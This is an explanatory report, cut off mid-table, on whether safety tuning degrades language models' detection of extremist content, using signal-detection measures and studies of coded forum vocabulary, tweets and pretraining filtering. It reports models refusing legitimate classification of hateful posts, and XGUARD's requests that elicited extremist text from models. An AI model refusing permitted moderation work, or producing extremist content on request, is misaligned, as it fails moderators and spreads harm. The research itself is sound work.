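# Does safety tuning against toxic content make language models worse at detecting extremist ideology?

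## What the question asks and how detection is measured

Safety tuning is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests and avoid toxic output. Moderators and researchers also use these models to judge whether a post, forum thread or piece of propaganda is extremist. This raises the concern that training against toxic text makes a model worse at recognising extremist text. A model that has learned to avoid hateful material might judge it badly, but it might also judge it better, because safety tuning exposes it to many examples of what people consider harmful.

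Consider a moderator who pastes the following invented post into a chat model and asks for a yes or a no: is this extremist?

The question is whether safety tuning against toxic content makes language models worse at detecting extremist ideology, which can be expressed in polite language. For example, this passage contains no slurs or insults, but it advocates expelling people because of their ancestry: "We wish other peoples well. But ours will only survive in a country of its own, and everyone who is not of European descent will have to leave it."

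Suppose a moderator asks a model whether a post is extremist. The post contains no slurs or insults, but it calls for the expulsion of millions of people because of their ancestry. If the model answers no, the cause could be safety tuning, the pretraining data, or a definition of extremism that the moderator and the model don't share. One wrong answer isn't enough to determine which.

### The stages of training

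Developers build a chat model in stages, and they work against toxic text by different means at each one.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents, mostly web pages, and gets most of its knowledge of white-supremacist doctrine from them. Developers commonly remove toxic documents from the collection (pretraining filtering) so that the model won't reproduce them. De Kock, Talat and colleagues point out in *IYKYK* (2025) that this could also limit how well the model handles extremist in-group language. Many toxic documents still get through. In *Beyond the pale* (2026), Nikolaev and Mattheis searched a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, the open collection used to train the OLMo models. They conclude that Dolma probably contains hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist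 content or hate speech, and they consider this estimate a lower bound.

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example dialogues, each pairing a request with a good reply, until it responds in the same way. Developers choose the replies, so few are abusive.

Safety tuning uses much the same methods for a narrower purpose. *DANGERLENS* (2026) describes it as teaching the model to refuse, redirect or otherwise avoid harmful assistance, partly through demonstrations and partly through preference optimisation, in which the model learns to favour the better of two candidate replies. This stage changes which replies the model tends to give, but deletes nothing from what it has already read. A loss of detection here would therefore differ from one caused by a gap in the pretraining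 data, because the model would have read the relevant material but later training would have kept it out of the answer.

In released models, instruction tuning and safety tuning are hard to separate. Developers often mix refusals in with ordinary training dialogues, and many publish only a base model and a finished chat model. Comparing those two models therefore shows only the combined effect of both kinds of tuning.

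### Toxic text and extremist text

Toxic content is text that is insulting, hateful or threatening on its surface. In research, the term has often meant text that scores high on Perspective API, a service that Google's Jigsaw team maintains. Perspective API defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a ...", as quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls the service the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically. It will go offline after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but years of published results rely on its scores.

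That is a definition of bad manners. Extremist ideology is a worldview that justifies hostility or violence against an out-group, and people can express it in any tone they like. Four invented posts show how the two come apart:

| Post | Toxic? | Extremist? |
|---|---|---|
| "They are vermin, and our people won't be safe until we have driven out every last one." | Yes | Yes |
| "You're a pathetic idiot and nobody on this forum can stand you." | Yes | No |
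| "We wish other peoples well, but everyone who is not of European descent will have to leave." | No | Yes |
| "Forty refugee families moved here last year, and the school has hired two more teachers." | No | No |

A toxicity filter would stop the vermin post and the personal insult, and let the polite call for expulsion through.

Real extremists also write polite posts. Hemphill's *Very Fine People*, a report for the Anti-Defamation League, compared about a million posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront and from alt-right Twitter accounts with ordinary Reddit comments. The white supremacists used less profanity than is common on social media. Some keep their posts polite deliberately. *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language* (Yoder, Diab and colleagues, 2023) cites a Stormfront user who tells others how to get past moderators on other sites. The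 user says that posts about preserving the white race should be fine as long as they don't degrade other races.

Toxicity scores can miss hateful posts. In *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025), Islamophobic samples averaged 0.67 on Perspective's scale and antisemitic ones 0.40. The usual cut-off is 0.5, so a post with the average antisemitic score would have passed as non-toxic. In *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), a study of the social network Parler that measured hate speech and toxicity separately, the toxicity classifier gave 0.84 to a crude insult against a named person and only 0.51 to "Catch them and throw them all in prison".

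Text can also be hateful without being extremist. Nikolaev and Mattheis had language models flag extremist documents in the Dolma sample, and Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the flagged documents closely. She classed ten as extremist, six as hate speech without any extremist narrative, and four as news articles about extremists or terrorism. Most of the rest were fiercely partisan or came from political settings she couldn't judge without more context.

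Definitions of extremism also differ enough to change the right answer. Nikolaev and Mattheis used three definitions. The British government's definition covers the promotion of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims, for example, to destroy the fundamental rights of others. J. M. Berger defines extremism as the belief that the in-group's success or survival can never be separated from hostile action against an out-group. Alex Schmid lists traits such as intolerance, hostility to democracy and a preference for violence over persuasion. De Kock and colleagues, in separate work, define extremist ideologies as those that promote violence against an out-group. The moderator's post fits the British definition, and it fits Berger's well because it ties survival to expulsion. But it never mentions violence, so someone applying de Kock and colleagues' definition strictly could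 reasonably label it non-extremist.

From the same 200,000 documents, the model Gemma 4 extracted 301 under Berger's definition of extremism, 205 under Schmid's and 195 under the British one. Berger's definition produced about 50% more flags than either of the others, though only the wording of the prompt had changed and the model had no further training. Any comparison of a model before and after tuning therefore has to use the same definition.

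Even with a fixed definition, people disagree about how to label short posts. Human annotators of one set of tweets that Yoder and colleagues used for testing agreed barely more than they would by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). Such noisy reference labels make every model look worse at separating the classes than it is.

### Four ways to miss the post

Even if the definition is settled and the right answer about the moderator's post is yes, the model can still fail to give that answer. The remedy depends on the reason it fails.

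A safety-tuned model may miss an extremist post because it never learned the relevant material. Filtering may have removed most white-supremacist writing from the pretraining data, or the post may rely on coded forum language that outsiders rarely see. The base model would then miss the post too, so safety tuning would not be the cause.

After tuning, the model may no longer be able to tell polite calls for expulsion from ordinary political argument, which it could do before. Making it quicker to flag posts wouldn't help, because it would flag ordinary posts along with extremist ones. Alternatively, the model's internal states may still carry the distinction while its answers no longer reflect it, but the effect is the same for a moderator, who sees only the answers.

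Safety tuning may raise the threshold at which a model labels a post extremist, even if the model still ranks that post as more extremist than everyday political talk. If the model misses a post for this reason, an instruction to flag anything doubtful might well lead it to flag the post.

The model may also refuse to answer. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) distinguish between whether the content is toxic and whether the task is acceptable. They studied requests to rewrite hate speech in neutral words, but the same distinction applies to labelling. A request to classify a vicious post contains toxic content but has a legitimate purpose, so refusing it is a mistake. How much such refusals lower measured detection depends on how the researcher scores them, and a refusal is little evidence of which label the model would have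 given.

Tuning directly causes only two changes in judgement, the lost distinction and the raised threshold. Only the lost distinction reduces discriminability, the ability to separate the two classes wherever the threshold sits. A model that never learned the material also has poor discriminability, but tuning did not cause it. For models that answer factual questions, Cacioli (2026) concludes in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that poor discrimination calls for better training data or a better architecture, whereas a badly placed threshold only needs adjusting.

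### Recall, false alarms and d′

Recall is the share of extremist texts that a model flags. Most people ask for this figure, but it is close to useless on its own, since a model that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Measuring detection also requires the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-extremist texts that the model flags.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, combines the two. It treats every post as giving the model some amount of evidence for "extremist". Ordinary posts form a bell curve at the low end of that scale and extremist posts form another one further up, with some overlap. The model flags whatever lies above its threshold. Discriminability is then the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread, and the usual symbol for it is d′ ("d-prime"):

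d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives this formula and one for the threshold, c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)], where a positive c means the model is cautious about flagging content.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts are extremist. Before tuning, the model flags 80% of the extremist posts and 10% of the others. After tuning, its recall falls to 64%. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

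| | Before tuning | After: threshold moved | After: real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist posts flagged (of 1,000) | 800 | 640 | 640 |
| Other posts flagged (of 9,000) | 900 | 360 | 900 |
| Recall | 80% | 64% | 64% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.11 | 1.64 |
| Accuracy (all posts) | 89.0% | 92.8% | 87.4% |

Recall fell by the same 16 points whether the threshold moved or the model became worse at telling extremist posts from ordinary ones. On a scale where ordinary posts centre on zero, extremist posts centre on 2.12 before tuning, and the model flags everything above 1.28. If only the threshold moves, it rises to 1.75, and the model misses 160 more extremist posts but wrongly flags 540 fewer ordinary ones. If the model becomes worse at detection, the threshold stays at 1.28 and the centre of the extremist posts falls to 1.64, closer to the ordinary posts. The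 model again misses 160 more extremist posts, but it wrongly flags as many ordinary posts as before.

Recall alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. Accuracy can mislead, because it rises in the moved-threshold example, where nine posts in ten are ordinary and the model wrongly flags fewer of them. Where positive cases are common, accuracy can instead rise when a model flags more readily. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that rates damaged buildings, explains how a greater readiness to flag can raise recall, accuracy and F1 (a score that balances recall against the share of flags that are correct) while discrimination stays the same or gets worse.

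The threshold measure c can also mislead. It rises from 0.22 to 0.70 when the threshold moves, as it should. But it also rises from 0.22 to 0.46 in the real loss, where the model's threshold stays the same, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves and that midpoint has shifted. Someone who looked only at c would wrongly conclude that the model had just become more cautious.

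### AUC, and what d′ takes for granted

A second measure of discriminability, the area under the curve (AUC), doesn't depend on any one threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strictest to laxest. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen extremist post scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the worked example, if the scores for extremist and ordinary posts form bell curves of equal spread, the AUC is 0.93 before tuning, 0.93 if tuning only moves the threshold, and 0.88 if tuning reduces discriminability.

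Yoder and colleagues report AUC because it doesn't depend on the share of extremist posts in a test set. In their three test sets, the share of white-supremacist posts ranged from 1.8% to 55%, which would make precision or F1 hard to compare. AUC needs a graded score for each post rather than a yes or no, and some tools supply one. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's moderation service as returning a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, plus a yes-or-no flag whose threshold the company does not disclose. A researcher who saves only the flags loses the scores that AUC needs. With an open chat model, a researcher can compute a score by subtracting the probability that the model's next word is "no" from the probability that it is "yes".

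The formula for d′ assumes that the two curves have equal spread, which may well be false for language models. Cacioli tested this assumption on three models answering factual questions, using a slope that equals 1 when the spreads match. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and lower in the two instruction-tuned models (roughly 0.5 to 0.65) than in the one base model (0.77 to 0.87). With a slope of 0.6, a pure threshold move from 10% to 4% false alarms would leave recall at about 71%, and d′ would appear to rise from 2.12 to 2.31 even though the model's discrimination was unchanged. The table's 64% recall at 4% false alarms would then hide a modest real loss of discrimination. Cacioli's evidence scores measured a model's confidence in its own answers, so the exact slopes may not carry over to labelling posts. Still, unequal spreads would distort comparisons of base and tuned models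 in particular, so AUC or several thresholds are safer there than a single d′.

Tuning can reduce discriminability itself, at least on other tasks. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave six base models and their tuned versions identical prompts asking whether a German text came from a human or an AI. The d′ of the answers fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and by 0.34 on average. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well throughout, so the distinction survived inside the models but didn't reach their answers. Counting yes and no answers would have missed most of this, because in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The study compared base models with finished assistants, so it doesn't isolate the effect of safety tuning. Tuning also improved some results. When Laubrock asked whether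 statements containing a "not" were true, several base models answered poorly and their tuned versions answered well.

Tuning also seems to have made harmful and harmless requests easier to tell apart inside Google's Gemma-7B. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tests a method that classifies requests from signals inside a model. The method averaged 68% accuracy with the base version and 94% with the instruction-tuned one. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 91% on one set of harmful requests and from 66% to 100% on a set of everyday instructions, and moving the threshold in one direction could not have produced both gains. But these were requests for a model's help, many of them openly harmful, while the moderator's post is politely worded and contains no request to the model.

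## Tests of language models on extremist material

Some extremist posts get past a toxicity filter because they are politely worded, and others because they use coded language, which a reader who doesn't know the code cannot recognize as extremist. For example, on forums for incels (short for "involuntary celibates", a misogynistic online movement), "going ER" means committing a mass murder of women. The initials stand for Elliot Rodger, a mass murderer whom incels treat as an icon.

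### Coded words from two forums

To test models on this vocabulary, de Kock and colleagues collected all the public posts on Stormfront and on the forum Incels up to November 2024, 19.4 million in total. To build a reliable list of in-group words, they first used a statistical method to pick 3,050 candidates per forum whose pattern of use tied them closely to the community. For each forum, a doctoral researcher who specialises in such groups then judged each candidate with the help of ten example posts. The test was whether seeing the word somewhere neutral, such as Twitter, would make it more likely that the writer belonged to the group.

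The lists include invented words ("looksmaxx", to improve one's appearance), ordinary words with a second meaning, and names that matter to the group. In a pilot on 50 words per forum, the specialists and one author agreed well, with a kappa of 0.76 for one forum and 0.79 for the other. Judging a word with ten examples seems much easier than judging a single tweet.

Seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 2.5 families then did two tasks. The classification task was to decide whether a given word was in-group language, and the retrieval task was to list all the in-group words in a post. Only Llama 3.3, the 70-billion-parameter model that had classified best on both forums, did a third task, defining words.

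| | Stormfront | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate words | 3,050 | 3,050 |
| In-group words among them | 399 | 1,401 |
| Best F1 in classification | 64.4% | 80.0% |
| F1 for flagging every candidate | 23% | 63% |
| Correct definitions, given ten example posts | 73.5% | 90.3% |

The gap between the two F1 scores makes Stormfront look harder than it was. F1 depends on how common the in-group words are, and they were over three times as common among the incel candidates. Going by the word counts, a model that flagged every candidate would score 63% on the incel list but only 23% on Stormfront's. Many incel words are also easy to spot from their spelling, since 570 of them contain one of seven fragments such as "cel", "maxx" or "pill". Without those words, the best incel score fell to 71.0%.

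Adding context to the prompt raised the best F1 by 9.5 points on Stormfront and 10.0 on Incels. The barest version gave only the word and a definition of in-group language. A fuller version added that the research was about extremism, named the forum and its ideology, and gave examples of what should count.

Adding example posts to the fuller instructions, by contrast, raised recall for most models but lowered precision (the share of flags that are correct), and F1 did not consistently improve. De Kock and colleagues suggest that showing posts from an extremist forum links the word to the group in the model's input. The changes in recall and precision look more like a lower threshold for flagging than a better grasp of the vocabulary, although these measures alone cannot rule out some change in how well the models separate extremist language from other language.

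The models' judgements also depended on the task. When the models picked words out of a post, they gave the same label as when they judged words one at a time in 71% of incel cases and 79% of Stormfront cases. Two moderation tools using the same model could therefore treat about a quarter of the words differently if they were built on different tasks.

### Words the model misread

Flagging a word is easier for a model than defining it. Specialists graded 300 of Llama 3.3's definitions per forum and prompt as correct, partly correct or incorrect. For incel words, 44.7% of the definitions were correct with the bare prompt, compared with 90.3% with full instructions and ten example posts.

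Llama mistranslated an incel post describing a film in which "normies", or ordinary people, are "roping" while others are "going ER". "Roping" means killing oneself, and "going ER" means committing mass murder. Llama's translation has the first group forming romantic relationships and the second experiencing "extreme emotional distress or rage". A moderator who relied on it would miss the references to suicide and mass murder.

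Both errors make the post milder, as safety tuning might, but ignorance explains them at least as well. Llama did not soften a Stormfront post in the same way. It correctly identified the group the writer wanted to join as the Ku Klux Klan, and it correctly expanded the greeting KIGY as "Klansman I Greet You". But it seems to have guessed from the spelling when it expanded KLASP as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount", which actually stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", and when it sometimes took words ending in "-cel" to be about excelling. These few examples can't rule out softening.

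Refusals explain little of the result, because Llama declined to define a term in only a few cases, mostly when the prompt gave no research purpose.

That prompt makes the rise from 44.7% to 90.3% harder to interpret. The better prompt supplied a legitimate purpose and the name of the forum as well as ten posts, so the model may have improved as much because the request appeared legitimate as because it contained more information. The intermediate prompts help separate these effects. For incel words, adding one post to the full instructions improved the definitions slightly, and adding ten improved them substantially. These prompts all gave the same purpose and forum, so that part of the gain came from the posts.

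On Stormfront, one example post helped a lot, and nine more added little. De Kock and colleagues think this is because Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols, whose meaning ordinary context doesn't reveal. Ten posts containing KLASP might show that it is a friendly way to sign off, but not what the letters stand for. Examples can also mislead. All ten example posts for "Apache", which can refer to a transphobic meme, were about helicopters.

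### Further training on forum posts

If missing knowledge is the problem, training a model on more extremist text should help. De Kock and colleagues tested this with XLM-T, a different type of model called an encoder, which turns text into numbers that a classifier can use instead of writing replies. XLM-T had been trained to fill in missing words, most recently in 200 million tweets. The researchers continued that training on about 9 million posts from each forum, then trained the model to label radical content.

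The labelled posts came from Counter, a dataset presented in *Beyond Dataset Creation* (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024). It has 2,650 posts each in English and French and 2,499 in Arabic, from sources that include Facebook, Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and 4chan. Most of the English and French posts are far-right, and most of the Arabic ones are jihadist. Each post has one label for its call for action, on five levels from none to very high, and another for its radicalisation level, on six levels from neutral content through propaganda and dehumanisation to calls for action against others. Riabi and colleagues define radical content as expressing a radical perspective in opposition to a political, social or religious system. This is broader than de Kock and colleagues' definition of extremism, which requires the promotion of violence.

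The scores below are for English posts. They are macro-F1 scores, meaning that the researchers calculated F1 for each level and took the average.

| Further training on | Call for action | Radicalisation level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.6 | 56.4 |
| Incel posts | 68.1 | 59.6 |
| Stormfront posts | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| Both | 66.7 | 60.0 |

The largest gain was 5.2 points, from 56.9 to 62.1 on radicalisation level. It came from further training on incel posts when the classifier was also trained to predict each post's ideology. Training on misogynistic posts therefore helped the model grade posts that were mostly far-right. Stormfront is closer to those posts in ideology, yet training on it alone slightly lowered the call-for-action score. Perhaps the model mainly learned how people write on hostile forums, and less about any particular doctrine. Results in French were mixed, and when the classifier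 had no additional task, the radicalisation score fell in all three versions. A weak effect in French is to be expected, since nearly all the forum text was in English.

XLM-T had no safety tuning, yet it still benefited from training on extremist text. A model can therefore do poorly at this task simply because its training data contained too little of the relevant language. Filtering pretraining data might leave the same gap in chat models, but de Kock and colleagues did not vary any model's pretraining data.

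A gain of 5 points is also small compared with the disagreement over Counter's labels. The original labels came from a contractor, and two linguists later relabelled the French posts and a large sample of the English ones. Agreement on the English posts was low, with a kappa of 0.26 for radicalisation level and 0.13 for call for action. For French the figures were 0.50 and 0.43. Riabi and colleagues then trained a classifier on the contractor's labels for the French call-for-action task. The same predictions scored 65.7 against the contractor's labels and 52.6 against the majority vote of all three annotators, a difference of about 13 points.

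Exact-label scores also don't measure how well a classifier ranks posts. Riabi and colleagues trained one version of XLM-T to choose a post's urgency level and another to predict a number, which they rounded to the nearest level. On the English posts, the second version's macro-F1 was 56.2, about 8 points lower than the first's. But it was slightly better at ranking posts from mildest to most urgent, with a rank correlation of 0.78 against 0.75. A moderator with time to read only the hundred most urgent posts might therefore prefer the second version.

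### Extremist tweets and the effect of the prompt

Moderators have to judge whole posts, and recognising coded words is only part of that. In *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge tweets from May 2023. Both models are now several generations old, but the study reports true and false positives and negatives, so readers can calculate recall and the false-positive rate.

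The researchers searched for tweets using a set of far-right keywords and a set of far-left keywords. Three of them labelled each tweet and settled disagreements by discussion, which left 542 tweets. They counted a tweet as extremist if it incited violence, even implicitly, or if it promoted or justified prejudice or hostility based on attributes such as race or religion. The moderator's polite post about expulsion would be extremist by this standard.

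The tweets were selected by keyword, so a tweet in the far-left set may come from a right-wing user attacking the left, and the reverse also happens. Differences between the sets are therefore differences in topic, and only loosely in ideology.

Each model labelled 100 tweets from each set. The first prompt asked whether the post was extremist without defining the word. The second added a one-sentence definition of an extremist post as one that spreads extreme views that can fuel hate or conflict, and that harms people and society. The third also told the model to act as a politically neutral expert. Each cell in the table gives recall, then the false-alarm rate.

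| Prompt | GPT-3.5, far-right set | GPT-4, far-right set | GPT-3.5, far-left set | GPT-4, far-left set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 100% / 61% | 95% / 41% | 88% / 38% | 83% / 24% |
| Short definition | 97% / 51% | 100% / 27% | 97% / 38% | 68% / 0% |
| Short definition, expert role | 98% / 59% | 100% / 24% | 92% / 24% | 70% / 0% |

GPT-3.5 found every extremist tweet in the far-right set when the prompt gave no definition, but it also flagged 25 of the 41 non-extremist tweets. A platform that removed every tweet the model flagged would have taken down most of the legitimate posts in the sample.

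In the far-right set, the short definition raised GPT-4's recall and reduced its false alarms, so the model separated the two classes better. In the far-left set, recall and false alarms both fell, as happens when the threshold for a positive label rises.

With the third prompt, GPT-4 missed none of the extremist tweets in the far-right set and 20 of the 66 in the far-left set. The full counts suggest that most of this difference comes from GPT-4's threshold for flagging tweets, so recall alone exaggerates the difference in its ability to recognise extremism. With half a tweet added to each count, a common correction for rates of exactly 0% or 100%, d′ is about 3.1 for the far-right set and 2.7 for the far-left set, which means GPT-4 separated the classes almost equally well in both. The threshold measure c is about −0.9 for the far-right set and +0.8 for the far-left set, which means GPT-4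 flagged tweets more readily in the far-right set. These values are rough because the sets contain only 41 and 34 non-extremist tweets.

Dong and colleagues concluded from GPT-4's explanations that the model was especially sensitive to words about race and ethnicity, and sometimes flagged harmless posts that contained them. It tended to treat political hostility as mere disagreement. Either the pretraining data or safety tuning that concentrated on racist language could produce this pattern. The study cannot separate the two because it did not include a version of GPT-4 from before its safety tuning.

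The researchers' labels may also account for some of the misses. One tweet they labelled extremist lists complaints about Democrats, including that they defund the police and shelter illegal immigrants. Another calls people racist for assuming that non-white people at a rally belonged to Antifa, and mocks Trump's supporters. GPT-4 labelled the second tweet non-extremist, and many people would agree with that label.

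A fourth prompt replaced the short definition with a long one, divided into categories such as direct threats, glorification of violence and prejudice. The researchers expected this to work best, but it often led to more misses than the third prompt. One tweet called a US senator "the best politician our money can buy" and used the acronym ZOG. With the long definition, GPT-4 correctly explained that ZOG means "Zionist Occupied Government", an antisemitic conspiracy theory. It added that the tweet could be seen as fostering prejudice, but answered no because the tweet did not meet all the criteria, although the prompt required only one. With the shorter definition and the expert role, it answered yes.

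With the ZOG tweet, a useful counterpart to KLASP, GPT-4 interpreted the code correctly, didn't refuse, and identified the prejudice, but mislabelled the tweet because it misapplied the definition. A researcher who recorded only the final answer could easily have attributed the error to a lack of knowledge about the code or to safety tuning.

Dong and colleagues also trained BERT, an older encoder, on up to 280 of their labelled tweets. Its best results were close to a tie with GPT's. On the far-right set, BERT reached an average F1 of 0.93 and GPT-4 reached 0.92, while on the far-left set BERT and GPT-3.5 both reached 0.90. Dong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the best GPT results beat the best BERT results. When BERT was trained on one set and tested on the other, its F1 was mostly between 0.70 and 0.78. Flagging every tweet would have given 0.74 on the far-right set and 0.80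 on the far-left set, so what BERT learned from one set was almost no use on the other. The forum posts that helped XLM-T across ideologies had no labels. Training on varied unlabelled text may transfer better than training on one group's labels, though the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

### Newer models given the same definition

Later models differ just as much in how readily they flag documents. Nikolaev and Mattheis ran their search of Dolma with Gemma 4 and three other models, and had a fifth, GPT-4o mini, check each flagged document. The table gives the results for the British definition.

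| Model | Documents flagged | Accepted by GPT-4o mini | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 587 | 225 | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 519 | 221 | 43% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 315 | 195 | 62% |
| Gemma 4 | 195 | 150 | 77% |

The two newer models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, flagged fewer documents, and GPT-4o mini accepted a larger share of what they flagged. Gemma probably missed some extremist documents by flagging less, since GPT-4o mini accepted 75 fewer documents from Gemma than from Llama. But GPT-4o mini is also a language model, and the documents it accepted may not be extremist. Nikolaev and Mattheis didn't check the documents that the models left unflagged, so the recall of all four models is unknown.

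Llama 3.3 was also inconsistent. It flagged 1,356 documents under Berger's definition alone, but only 1,262 when the prompt asked whether a document met any of the three definitions. A consistent model would flag at least as many in the second case. The same model did best on the coded words from Stormfront and Incels, though Nikolaev and Mattheis ran a compressed version of it. Doing well on coded words evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will apply a definition of extremism consistently to whole documents.

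### Writing extremist text and sorting it

None of these results shows how detection varies with a model's reluctance to produce extremist text. *XGUARD* (Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues, 2025) does not show this either, although it reports a production rate and a "classification success rate" for six open models. The researchers sent each model 3,840 requests designed to draw out extremist content. They also gave five of the models additional safety tuning, in which a standard disclaimer replaced the most dangerous replies in the training examples, and measured their production rates again.

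| Model | Requests that produced extremist text | After additional safety tuning | Classification success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 97% | 74% | 30% |
| DeepSeek | 83% | 68% | 28% |
| Vicuna | 75% | 77% | 51% |
| Mistral | 71% | 76% | 34% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 95% | 40% |
| Llama 3 | 3% | not reported | 42% |

The classification success rate in the last column is the share of a model's extremist outputs that were put in the correct one of four categories: attack planning, propaganda, tactical learning or recruitment. Llama 3 was the base model for every stage, so it apparently sorted the texts from all six models. Vicuna's 51% would then mean that Vicuna's texts were the easiest to sort. Abishethvarman and colleagues interpret it in much the same way, as a sign that Vicuna's failures are easier to detect and classify. The rate doesn't measure how well each model would recognise an extremist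 post by someone else.

Even if the column measured detection, it wouldn't support the worry about safety tuning. Models that produced less extremist text tended to have higher classification success, with a rank correlation of −0.6. But with six models, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The models also differ in their developers and training data, and the figure for Llama 3 is based on only about 120 texts, compared with over 3,700 for Gemma.

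The additional safety tuning is more informative because it allows each model to be compared with itself. Gemma and DeepSeek produced less extremist text after the tuning, but the other three models produced more, with Llama 2 rising from 58% to 95%. Training meant to make a model safer therefore can't be assumed to do so. The researchers could have tested the effect on detection directly by also having the models label a set of extremist and ordinary posts before and after this tuning.

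### Missing knowledge or lost ability

None of these studies compares a model's detection before and after safety tuning. De Kock and colleagues tested finished instruction-tuned models on coded words, and Dong and colleagues tested such models on tweets. Their scores show how well those models did with particular prompts, but not how well the same models would have done without safety tuning.

The best evidence about the cause is that Llama 3.3 defined incel words far more accurately when given ten example posts, which do not change its weights. If safety tuning had destroyed its ability to interpret such language, the posts shouldn't have helped that much. More likely, the model did not know particular words or lacked a cue about which meaning to use. For instance, "fob" can be a device on a key ring or an insult for immigrants, and a prompt without context does not indicate which is meant.

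Safety tuning may also have stopped the model from using words it had learned unless the prompt gave a strong enough cue. Example posts would help in that case too, so the gain from context can't show whether the knowledge was suppressed or missing. An acronym such as KLASP would be a better test, because the posts around it don't reveal what the letters stand for. If a base model could expand the acronym but its safety-tuned version could not, even though the prompt gave a clear research purpose and the model didn't refuse, missing knowledge would no longer be enough to explain the failure.

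## Removing toxic text from pretraining data

If a model can't expand the acronym KLASP, its training data may not have included a page that explains it. De Kock and colleagues suggested that filtering leaves such gaps but did not test this. Other researchers have trained models on filtered and unfiltered text and compared how well they identify toxic posts.

### How filters choose documents

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on language models and found eight methods of keeping harmful text out of training data. The simplest is a word list. The developers of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, dropped every page that contained a word from a public list of mostly sexual terms. Another method is to score each document with a toxicity classifier and remove those that score above a chosen threshold. Dolma's developers used such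 a classifier. Some developers also block whole websites.

Many reports on language models give few details about how pretraining data was filtered. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no description of harm filtering in the reports on GPT-4 and Mixtral, two of the models that researchers tested on extremist tweets and forum vocabulary. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much extremist text was in those models' pretraining data.

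A word list treats a slur the same way whether it appears in a threat, a news report or a reply condemning it. Classifiers can consider the surrounding words, but they also make mistakes, as do even language models given a definition of extremism. Of the 30 flagged Dolma documents that a specialist read for Nikolaev and Mattheis, one argued against extremism and four were news articles. Losing such documents may hurt detection more than losing the same amount of abuse. For example, an article that explains ZOG gives the full name, while forum users usually assume their readers know it.

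Filters also remove harmless text about the groups that extremists target. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters over sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. At least one filter flagged 72,659 sentences. Among these, one of the filters, a list of sexual words, flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The automated systems also flagged a sentence that praised a drag queen as among the most compelling characters in a story.

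Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences, and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure may overstate how often filters go wrong on ordinary pages, because the researchers chose many sentences that the automated systems disagreed on. The students agreed moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.46.

The filters also let toxic text through. All four missed 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge, a model for screening chatbot inputs and outputs, classified as toxic and demeaning content. Polite extremist writing should get through even more easily, so a toxicity filter would probably remove the cruder posts but leave much white-supremacist doctrine in the data.

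Developers may also remove forum posts for reasons unrelated to toxicity. They often use quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied several filters to web pages that mention named people. A filter modelled on links that Reddit users had upvoted removed 33% to 45% of the mentions, depending on the people's gender and origin, while the sexual word list removed 2% to 4% and the toxicity classifiers removed less than 1%. Forum threads full of slang look little like an upvoted article, so a quality filter could easily remove more of them than a toxicity filter does.

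### Models trained on filtered text

In the most detailed test of toxicity filtering, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on datasets that differed in age, sources, quality or toxicity. For the toxicity experiments, they scored each document with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also trained a model with an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents.

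To test how well the models identified toxic text, they trained each one further on labelled posts and then had it judge new posts from the same datasets. To test how readily the models generated toxic text, they had each one continue a set of prompts 25 times, with no training beyond pretraining. The table gives results for a version of C4 without the original word-list filter. The identification column averages the AUC over four test sets, and the last column gives the share of harmless prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic.

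| Documents removed | Data kept | Average AUC | AUC on the hardest test set | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
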